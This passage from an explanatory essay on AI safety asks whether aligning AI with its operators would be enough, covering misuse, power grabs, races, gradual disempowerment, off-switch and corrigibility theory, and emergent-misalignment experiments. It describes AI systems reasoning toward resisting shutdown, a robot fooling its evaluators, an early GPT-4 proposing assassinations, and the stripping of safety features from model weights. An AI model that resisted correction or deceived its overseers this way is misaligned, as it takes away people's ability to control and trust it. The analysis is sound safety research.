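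Hänni also describes "small" alignment problems, which people can solve. One is to create something smarter than humanity that is safe to create. He thinks this is easy in a sense, because humanity will be a little smarter next year. Another is to end the present period of high risk, which people could do by recognising the danger and banning AGI. Meeting Yudkowsky's low bar for solving alignment is also a small problem. So is meeting Carlsmith's four conditions, since they allow a temporary solution. Hänni's argument therefore does not apply to their versions of the master problem.

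It is a more serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that AI will solve alignment once and for all, after which the other safety problems will become routine. In the notation of the sufficiency test, S(M) would never be true, so the time to move on to the other problems would never come. Hänni admits that people could accept this and still want AI systems to carry on the work indefinitely. He opposes that plan because he expects such a future to contain almost nothing meaningfully human.

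## The view that aligned AI would still leave major dangers

The future Hänni fears, with almost nothing human in it, could come about without any AI disobeying anyone. Several researchers make the same point about other disasters, and their arguments amount to a test of whether intent alignment is enough. Even if every AI, however capable, tried to do what its operator wanted, at least four dangers would remain: misuse, the seizure of power by a small group, races between developers, and a slow loss of human influence.

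### Misuse

Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus but lacks the skill could ask an AI to explain the steps he doesn't understand and find the mistakes in his plan. If he is the AI's operator, the AI would help him because it is aligned with him.

As with the hackers, the result is different if the operator is the AI's developer and forbids such help. Intent alignment would then prevent misuse by customers when the AI recognises it, but not misuse by the developer. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "bad principal problem" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. The principal is whoever the AI is aligned with, and a principal who wants to do harm can do more of it with a more obedient AI. One of their examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance.

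People can also make themselves the principal of an AI that somebody else built. According to Guest and colleagues, anyone who had a language model's weights in 2023 could remove most of its safety features with consumer-grade computers and hundreds of dollars. The model then follows its new owner's instructions. So how much misuse remains after intent alignment depends heavily on who can obtain the weights, which is a matter of security and law.

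### Seizure of power by a small group

Dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can ignore an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how obedient AI could remove this limit. If a government handed over its army, police and administration to AI, the people who could have stopped a coup by refusing to take part would no longer hold those jobs. Whoever controlled the AI could then give an order that human soldiers would have refused, and the AI would carry it out. A group outside the state might not need the existing army, since it could build an automated one.

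A small group could also gain power through economic growth. Let A and B follow the same growth path, with A ahead by a fixed length of time. If the doubling time hardly changes over that period, then:

A's wealth ÷ B's wealth = 2^(A's lead ÷ doubling time)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a small lead would become proportionally larger if growth kept speeding up, even if everyone followed the same growth path. As an illustration, if A is one year ahead of B, A is 7% richer when wealth doubles every ten years, twice as rich when it doubles every year, and 16 times as rich when it doubles every three months.

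*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from great power in a few hands must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The argument about armies meets this requirement, because a court needs people to enforce its rulings. The argument about growth is less complete, because a government can tax a very rich company or break it up unless the company has already used its influence to rewrite the rules.

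### Races between developers

Suppose two developers each want another six months to test a new AI, but both release early because each fears that the other will release first and win the customers or the military contracts. Universal intent alignment would remove the usual worry, that one of them will release an AI with the wrong goals. But a well-meaning AI can still make serious mistakes, and a hurried company may neglect its defences against thieves and jailbreaks. Haste may also lead two armies to automate their weapons before anyone understands how the weapons will react to each other.

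Competition also changes what operators ask AI to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those who don't prioritize gaining power will probably lose influence to those who do, and that this may create a risk of catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. For example, a company might prefer that its AI protect customers' privacy but tell it to collect more data because its rivals do. The AI is then aligned with what the company wants under pressure, which may be very different from what all the companies would choose if they could agree.

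Races also make universal intent alignment harder to achieve. One reply is that any developer with a working method would use it, since a superintelligence that went wrong would kill the developer's own staff along with everyone else. That reason is strong if the danger is obvious and the method takes little time or money, but much weaker if the method would delay a release by a year and the developer thinks its AI is probably fine without it.

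### Gradual disempowerment

The fourth danger can develop gradually, without anyone intending harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn that money by working.

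The process could then go as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people still easier to replace.
2. People earn a shrinking share of income, so companies have less reason to make what people want. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early signs could be reassuring.
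3. Governments collect their taxes from AI companies and automate their police and officials. They then need citizens less, and have less reason to educate them or listen to them.
4. AI produces and spreads more of the culture. In the past, an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to die out along with their community. An idea that AIs pass on can survive without healthy human followers.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to repair. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it solves their poverty, but they now depend on a state that doesn't depend on them.
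6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence what happens. They might still be comfortable, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, because at every step each AI may be doing exactly what its operator asked. That operator might be a manager who wants lower costs, a minister who wants shorter queues, or a lonely person who wants a companion.

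One objection is that if every AI obeys an operator, somebody must stay in control, so the danger is just concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that an owner who tells his AI to put people before profit will lose out to owners who don't, so even the owners have little choice. They also expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee it closely. This answer is convincing where competition is fierce, but less so where a few owners are far enough ahead to put people before profit without losing out.

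The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. The comparison may still understate the danger from AI, because oil never replaced Norway's voters, soldiers and judges.

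*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause strikes, political upheaval or a financial crash, any of which might slow AI down. That would weaken the case that people will lose power steadily, although a social collapse would also be a bad outcome.

### In the limit and at the margin

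Krueger argued in 2023 that the case for intent alignment as a way to prevent existential catastrophe is much weaker for moderate improvements than for perfect alignment. He suggested that the main effect of a moderate improvement might be a large increase in demand for AI.

To see how this could happen, take an invented example in which a company runs 100 AI agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year. It should expect 0.1 accidents a year. A better training method halves the chance for each agent, but the agents are now so much more useful that the company runs 300 of them:

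before: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 accidents a year
after: 300 × 0.0005 = 0.15 accidents a year

If the method had cut the chance to zero, the number of agents wouldn't have mattered. Whether real improvements behave like the one in the example depends on how strongly demand responds. Guest and colleagues note that training on human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which gave OpenAI more money to spend on later models. They also note that Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. Both points fit Krueger's suggestion, but neither shows how much of the demand came from better alignment.

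Guest and colleagues describe a related trap, the "dangerous valley". A developer bears only part of the cost of a disaster, so it may release an AI that is safe enough for its own purposes but not for everybody else's. Say, again with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer $1 billion and benefit society by $5 billion in all, while a disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and society $1,000 billion. If p is the probability of disaster, then:

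the developer gains on average if p < 1 ÷ 10 = 10%
society gains on average if p < 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%

If the probability of harm is 20%, the developer keeps the AI in the laboratory and nobody gets hurt. If alignment work lowers the probability to 5%, the developer releases the AI, and society can expect to lose $50 billion for a gain of $5 billion. Alignment work makes everyone better off only if it lowers the probability below 0.5%. A regulator who could block the release would also solve the problem, without further progress on alignment.

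Krueger doesn't think even perfectly aligned AI would be safe. He wrote in 2023 that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon. People with perfectly obedient superintelligent assistants would be in much the same position, because they would still have the same quarrels.

### Telling whether an AI is aligned

The sufficiency test assumes that every AI is aligned, but not that anyone knows this. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger treats assurance as a separate problem because of how developers make AI. They reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour instead of writing goals into the AI, and afterwards they can't easily find out what its goals are. He therefore advises people not to believe a company that calls its model aligned unless the company can give strong justification for the claim.

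Rewarding an AI for what looks right can teach it behavior that only looks right. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A more capable AI might fool them deliberately. Krueger adds that companies plan to have AI build its successors, which may work so differently that the old training methods and tests no longer apply.

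Partial success at alignment can make people wrongly confident that AI is safe. In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that was sometimes openly hostile to its users. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make it less blatantly misaligned, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The chatbot did little harm and drew attention to a real problem. A polite one might have persuaded people that the problem was under control, even if the same methods would fail on stronger models.

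Krueger objects that people switch between two meanings of "alignment", one that includes assurance and one that doesn't. Under the first, nobody has solved alignment until they can tell that they have. When a researcher reports that alignment is going well, listeners may assume that somebody has checked. He also objects when people use "solve alignment" to mean "make AI go well", because they assume away coups and companies that use AI for profit at people's expense, which he thinks are critically important. All the confusions he lists make the situation look better than it is.

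### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Intent alignment may increase the danger of misuse as well as leaving it unsolved. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, so they can use it to dominate everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the danger of misuse is real but reject the proof that alignment leads to it. In the proof, an AGI aligned with a group gives no weight to the interests of people outside it, which leaves them unprotected. But if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody whose interests matter is left out. The definition of alignment therefore doesn't settle whether alignment leads to misuse.

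In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to carry them out. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version. The episode shows that helpfulness and harmlessness can come from separate rounds of training, so a malicious developer could leave out the training for harmlessness.

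A model without alignment training is less useful to a criminal because it is unpredictable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think catastrophic misuse of such a model would often be practically impossible. It would be easiest with an AI that keeps adjusting its goals to match its operator's, since a long criminal plan needs an assistant that stays obedient as the plan changes. An AI whose goals match its operator's only at the start is harder to misuse for such a plan, but it may become misaligned when the operator's goals change.

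The trade-off has exceptions. An AGI with the goal of resisting misuse might be very good at it, though companies have little reason to sell an assistant that refuses customers' requests. Research on robustness seems less likely to help criminals, because it stabilises a model's behaviour without making it easier to redirect. Social measures such as easing races, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could reduce both dangers.

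Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that whether work on alignment increases misuse is "a contingent empirical question". They find it plausible that some influential techniques do, but they cover only a few and don't measure the effect. They say alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse, depending on how much it reduces the risk of takeover.

### An invented example with three risks

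A simple calculation shows what is at stake. The figures are invented. Say that the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10% from misalignment, 5% from misuse and 5% from structural causes such as races and gradual disempowerment. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 18.8%

| Case | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural causes | At least one |
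|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing solved | 10% | 5% | 5% | 18.8% |
| Misalignment removed | 0% | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Misalignment removed, misuse rises | 0% | 8% | 5% | 12.6% |
| All three halved | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

In this example, intent alignment fails the sufficiency test but is still very valuable because it removes nearly half of the total risk. The reduction falls to about a third if misuse risk rises to 8%, and to zero if it rises to 14.5%. Halving all three risks helps about as much as eliminating misalignment, so measures that reduce several risks at once deserve attention even if they eliminate none of them.

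Nobody knows the real figures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found little basis for great confidence either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large existential risk or that it is no such risk at all. The example also treats all catastrophes as equally bad and ignores their order, although an early AI takeover would prevent later misuse by people.

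The assumption of independence matters most, and it could fail because a fierce race could make all three catastrophes more likely together. Without it, the same three starting figures allow very different results. If the misuse and structural catastrophes would happen only in cases where misalignment would also cause one, the total risk is 10%. Removing misalignment would then leave between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the other two overlap. At 10%, solving alignment would not reduce the total risk, because one of the other two would happen in every case where misalignment would have caused a catastrophe. If no two catastrophes would ever happen in the same case, the total is 20% and solving alignment halves it.

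### Could alignment deal with the rest after all?

Defenders of alignment can reply that the test uses too weak a form of it. An AI with the values of humanity as a whole wouldn't help anyone cause a pandemic or stage a coup. This is right, and value alignment would cover much more than intent alignment does. But the people who control an AI can often retrain it, and companies have a commercial reason to align it with paying customers. Nearly every AI would also need the right values, because a company whose AI refused to displace workers might lose business to one whose AI didn't refuse. If "alignment" also includes making sure that people build only AIs with the right values, it means alignment in the broad sense, which covers these dangers by definition.

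Another reply is that aligned AI could warn people before they do something disastrous, which could probably prevent many disasters that come from ignorance. If good advice cut the risks of misuse and structural catastrophe in the invented example from 5% to 2% each, the total after solving misalignment would be only about 4%. But a warning wouldn't deter a would-be dictator, who intends the result, and it may not stop two developers in a race who already know they are taking a foolish risk but are each afraid to stop first. AI could help the developers draft an agreement and check that both sides keep it, but they would still have to want one.

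The reply about misuse is that societies already deal with criminals who have dangerous technology. Guest and colleagues themselves recommend criminal penalties and fixing weaknesses in software. These methods work best when the state is stronger than the criminal and can survive a few failures. They work less well against an engineered pandemic, where one failure may be too many, and hardly at all when the state is the culprit. Guest and colleagues also suggest licences for developers and control over large computing clusters. Those measures would require substantial new institutions, so "routine further work" won't solve a problem that needs them.

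### Rival master problems

Critics of the view that alignment is the master problem could make the same mistake with another problem. Kulveit and colleagues' wording comes close to this. They use "alignment" for economies and states as well as for AI, meaning how well a system satisfies what people want. If every such system were aligned in this sense, gradual disempowerment wouldn't happen. But supposing that they all are is nearly the same as supposing that society goes well, so alignment in this sense passes the sufficiency test for the same trivial reason as alignment in the broad sense.

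Coordination is a more substantial candidate, since races make every other danger worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see some reason to prioritise social measures over narrowly technical ones, but they don't claim that coordination would solve everything. Even if all governments and AI companies could make agreements and keep them, dangers would remain. They could stop racing, but they still wouldn't know how to build a safe superintelligence, and they might all agree to release one that they wrongly believed was safe. A terrorist with stolen weights wouldn't be a party to the agreement. The governments might even coordinate against their own citizens.

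Yudkowsky thinks people would need a hundred years and unlimited retries to solve alignment. Coordination could give them the time, but not the retries. Coordination also isn't necessary for some problems. A single company can make its chatbot harder to jailbreak without anyone else's agreement, and a developer far ahead of its rivals can take its time.

Assurance would help only if aligned AIs weren't too rare and developers could test each AI before a dangerous one could escape. With a perfect test for intent alignment, developers could train one AI after another until one passed. If a fraction q of training runs produced an aligned AI, they would need 1/q runs on average, which is 10 if one in ten succeeds but a billion if one in a billion does.

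A reckless company could still ignore the result of a perfect alignment test, and gradual disempowerment could continue even if every AI passed. Such a test might also help a dictator. He may hesitate to hand his army to AI partly because he fears it will turn on him, and he could use the test to learn when he no longer had to worry.

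## Does accepting shutdown follow from having the right goals?

People who can't tell whether an AI is aligned will at least want to be able to switch it off. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it will let its overseers correct it, modify it or shut it down.

Having the right goals might be enough to make an AI corrigible. An AI that wants to give people what they want, and knows it may be mistaken about what that is, seems to have no reason to stop them from switching it off. This is the clearest case in which researchers have formally derived a solution to one safety problem from a solution to another.

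### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a theorem. An AI is considering an action that is worth some amount u to a human. The AI wants to do what is best for her but doesn't know u. It has three options:

- Act: it bypasses the off switch and takes the action, which yields u.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer: it tells the human its plan and waits. She either lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches it off, which yields 0.

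If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Deferring therefore yields u or 0, whichever is larger. Writing E for the average over everything the AI thinks u might be:

acting = E[u]
switching off = 0
deferring = E[max(u, 0)]

Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0. Its average can't be less than either alternative:

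E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So an AI that wants what is best for the human never does worse by deferring to her, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1:

acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
deferring: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The AI gains 2 by deferring because the human stops it exactly when its action would do harm. It would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed to lightning, which strikes whether the action is good or bad.

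Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one:

deferring: 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, and the AI then does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

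### Why deference fades

If the AI is certain that the action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10 × (1 − e). Any human error at all now makes deference a loss. Between these two cases, the AI's tolerance for human error shrinks as its confidence grows. If p is its probability that the action is good, and p is high enough for acting to look better than switching off, it defers only while:

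e < 2(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

This is awkward for anyone who hopes that solving value learning would also solve the other safety problems. The AI defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want. As value learning removes that uncertainty, the AI has less reason to let people overrule it.

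An AI that has learned the right values still has some reason to accept shutdown, because it may lack facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI that knows exactly what the human wants could still choose a plan she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks information she has. But this reason also weakens as the AI comes to know more than she does.

Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, because it can no longer tell good actions from bad ones, and that the loss tends to grow with the number of actions it can choose from.

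Later work has relaxed the assumptions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, which gives the AI new reasons to disable the switch. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop add a second AI, which may be hostile, and work out what the first one must believe about human rationality to stay corrigible.

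Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that people don't only misjudge what is good for them but also lie about their preferences, sometimes even to themselves. In his example, an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. It stops asking her once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. It would still have reason to ask if it were free to overrule her answer, but an off switch is supposed to give her the final say.

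### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about u only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then make its own choice. MIRI's objection to the approach expands on this difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

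*Updated deference* starts the argument with an AI that thinks that one of three sets of values is correct and that people know which one. While acting on the first set, the AI sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button and infers that the first set is wrong. If it can then only guess between the other two, it may expect the programmers to do better without it, so it lets them switch it off.

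But the AI may do better to stay on, study people until it has worked out which values are correct, and then pursue those values more skilfully than people could. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

The obvious fix, making the AI believe that it can't discover the correct values by watching people, would also remove its reason to let the programmers press the shutdown button. The AI would expect to learn nothing about those values from seeing the programmers walk to the button. If no evidence could ever show which values are correct, the AI would average over the possibilities and act as if its goal were fixed.

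None of this would matter if the AI learned the right values, but its designers may have made a mistake about what it should learn. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and isn't sure what that colour is. Such an AI has a reason to listen to what people say about colours, but not to their objections to paperclips.

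This objection applies most clearly to an AI that can prevent its own shutdown and learn about people without their cooperation. For a weaker AI, asking people may be the easiest way to learn about them. An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain could therefore do so reliably through years of testing, then stop when it became powerful enough not to need to.

### A mistake in the goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI that is uncertain about human preferences and still ignores an order to shut down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI serves a human whose goals it has to infer.)

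In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. One time in ten, the programmers have got a sign wrong, so the AI takes the −50 for +54. It then prefers the risky action in either case, whatever she advises. The wrong sign and the bad risk coincide 5% of the time, which contributes this much to the average result:

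0.05 × (−50) = −2.5

No outcome is worth more than 2, so the good cases can't make up for this loss. Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help. Shutting down is never the best action by the faulty AI's values, so the AI can only interpret the order as one of the human's rare mistakes.

Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-wire the AI to obey the command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. The human gets 1 when the sign is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version does so, and the average is negative again.

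It seems fair to test a theorem about AI with the right goals on AI with the wrong ones. Designers wanted AI to be uncertain about its goals because they can't write human values down correctly. Neth observes that an AI's starting beliefs about those values are presumably just as hard to get right. If deference depends on those beliefs, the designers still have the problem they were trying to avoid.

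Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wants an AI to have a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. He also wants the AI to have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks the CIRL framework could feasibly describe such a system, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

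### Corrigibility as a separate problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already treated shutdown as a separate problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), and argued that uncertainty about goals wouldn't solve it. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

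They set five requirements for an AI with a shutdown button. It should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent the pressing;
3. have no incentive to cause it;
4. build other AI systems only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down seems the natural way to meet the first requirement, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If it is too small, the AI keeps the programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too large, the AI may do something alarming so that they press it.

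"Utility indifference" is an attempt to get the size exactly right by compensating the AI for whatever it would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues show how this can fail, using a coin toss that is worth 10 to the AI if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI's compensation for shutdown is 10. The AI builds the arm because it then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, instead of 5 from watching.

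An indifferent AI also won't accept any inconvenience to ensure that the machines it builds can be switched off, which violates the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all five requirements.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to have one. It describes a way to alter an AI's goal that meets every requirement except the fourth, and an extension that addresses the fourth.

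Another recent approach trains AI agents to have no preference about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents could make an episode longer by moving onto a button. Cullen and colleagues rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for choosing randomly between short and long episodes. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

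Thorstad objects that an indifferent agent gives up too much. If a short episode offers 2 coins and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the 100, while an indifferent one chooses at random and collects 51 on average. The loss has no upper limit, because the indifferent agent keeps choosing at random however many coins the long episode offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

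*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes back to deriving shutdown from human preferences. In its model, people tell the AI what they want done and whether they want it to shut down. The preference about shutdown must not depend on the task, so the shutdown command works like an emergency stop. Accepting shutdown then follows from serving people's preferences, but only because those preferences include a separate one about shutdown.

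### Who needs the switch?

Those who think accepting shutdown follows from having the right goals can reply that an AI with correct values needs no off switch. If it also knew the relevant facts, it would shut down whenever that was best and refuse only when refusing was best for everyone. On this view, corrigibility is a substitute for value alignment that people can drop once an AI has the right values.

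This is right about an AI whose values are correct, but the off switch is for cases where the values are wrong and nobody can tell. From the outside, an AI with excellent values that refuses a mistaken order looks the same as an AI with terrible values that refuses a sensible one. Until people can be confident which kind they have built, they need both kinds to obey. Under the derivation, an AI obeys if it means well and is suitably unsure, but people most need obedience from an AI that is sure and wrong.

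Thorstad thinks this may exaggerate the danger, because an AI's values don't have to be perfect for it to heed an urgent warning. He is responding partly to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It shows that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

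Thorstad argues that an emphatic request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be catastrophic, and that an agent that cares about people's preferences will also dislike disobeying them. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He adds that his own dog sometimes disobeys him but is not a threat to his life.

Thorstad's argument is a good reply to anyone who takes Thornley's theorem as proof that advanced AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but it doesn't give an engineer much to rely on. Thorstad's agent heeds the warning because it cares enough about people and understands what they mean. An engineer wants a shutdown switch in case the AI lacks that care or understanding. Carey's faulty AI also cares about serving the human, but it has mistaken a disaster for a benefit.

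### Exact and approximate solutions

The off-switch theorem holds only when the human judges perfectly (e = 0), in which case the AI never loses by deferring, however confident it is. If e is even slightly above 0, the AI will stop deferring once it is confident enough. With a human who errs once in a hundred decisions, this happens when the AI is about 99.5% sure.

Neth finds the same pattern in the AI's reasoning. The argument for deference draws on a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. No realistic computer can do this in every case, and an agent with any doubt about its own updating will sometimes do best by refusing to learn.

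Refusing to defer does no harm on average if the AI's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99.9% sure that the action is good when the true probability is only 50%, and the human errs 1% of the time:

| | By the AI's calculation | On average in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 9.97 | −5 |
| Deferring | 9.89 | 4.85 |

The AI acts to avoid an expected loss of 0.08, and the human is worse off by nearly 10. A small extra reward for deferring would prevent this mistake. But the reward needed grows with the stakes, and an AI that defers because of it has a reason to defer besides wanting what people want.

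An approximately aligned AI might still defer almost always, even though no approximate solution guarantees that it will. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Christiano is optimistic about training because rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown may make corrigibility a "stable attractor", a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. If so, developers would only have to get close to it. *The Veto Variable* accepts this as a serious reply but says it depends on whether the effect of training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

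In value learning, getting close to the right goal isn't always enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines an AI that infers a person's goal from her choices. Even if she is perfectly rational, her best choice can't make the AI certain of her true goal if it would also be a best choice under a wrong one. The remaining doubt may be harmless, or it may concern the point on which she wants to correct the AI.

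For any claim that solving a problem M would solve a problem P, there are therefore two claims to check:

exact: if M is completely solved, P is solved.
approximate: if M is solved with only small errors, P is solved with only small errors.

The first doesn't imply the second, which engineers need because they will never solve M completely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a result of the second kind. If an AI learns each part of its values with a small error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates any of the safety requirements stays within a known limit. But the paper derives this by making corrigibility a separate target, not from the AI's having learned human values in general.

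## Whether failures in trained models share a cause

The derivation about shutdown concerns idealised AIs. In real models, researchers can test for this kind of dependence by changing one thing about how they train a model and seeing which other behaviours change.

If several safety failures share a cause, training that produces one should also produce the others, and fixing that cause should reduce several at once. If the failures are separate, a model that has learned to lie should resist jailbreaks about as well as before, and each failure should require its own fix.

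The first prediction is easier to confirm than to interpret. If one kind of training produces five kinds of misbehaviour, the five can share a cause, but they may usually have separate ones. Similarly, poison in a town's water can make many people ill at once, though most illness has other causes.

### Training on one narrow task

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", for example recommending something dangerous or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave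 such answers.

In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model learned to write much the same code but didn't become broadly misaligned, so the bad code alone doesn't explain the effect. The first set of examples implied that the assistant would quietly harm the person it was helping, and the model seems to have learned something from that.

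Later work found signs of a common source inside the models. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the misbehaviour to internal representations that, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) puts it, correlate with "evil" personas. A model picks up such personas in pretraining, when it learns from text that includes villains as well as helpful people. Wang's group also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour generally, as one would expect if the earlier training had changed one thing.

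Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller open model in 2025. They located a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that distinguished misaligned answers from ordinary ones. Other copies of the model, trained on different bad examples, also behaved better when the researchers removed this same direction from them.

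Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow training. The change in activations on the training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with the change on unrelated test questions. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

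### Where the spread stops

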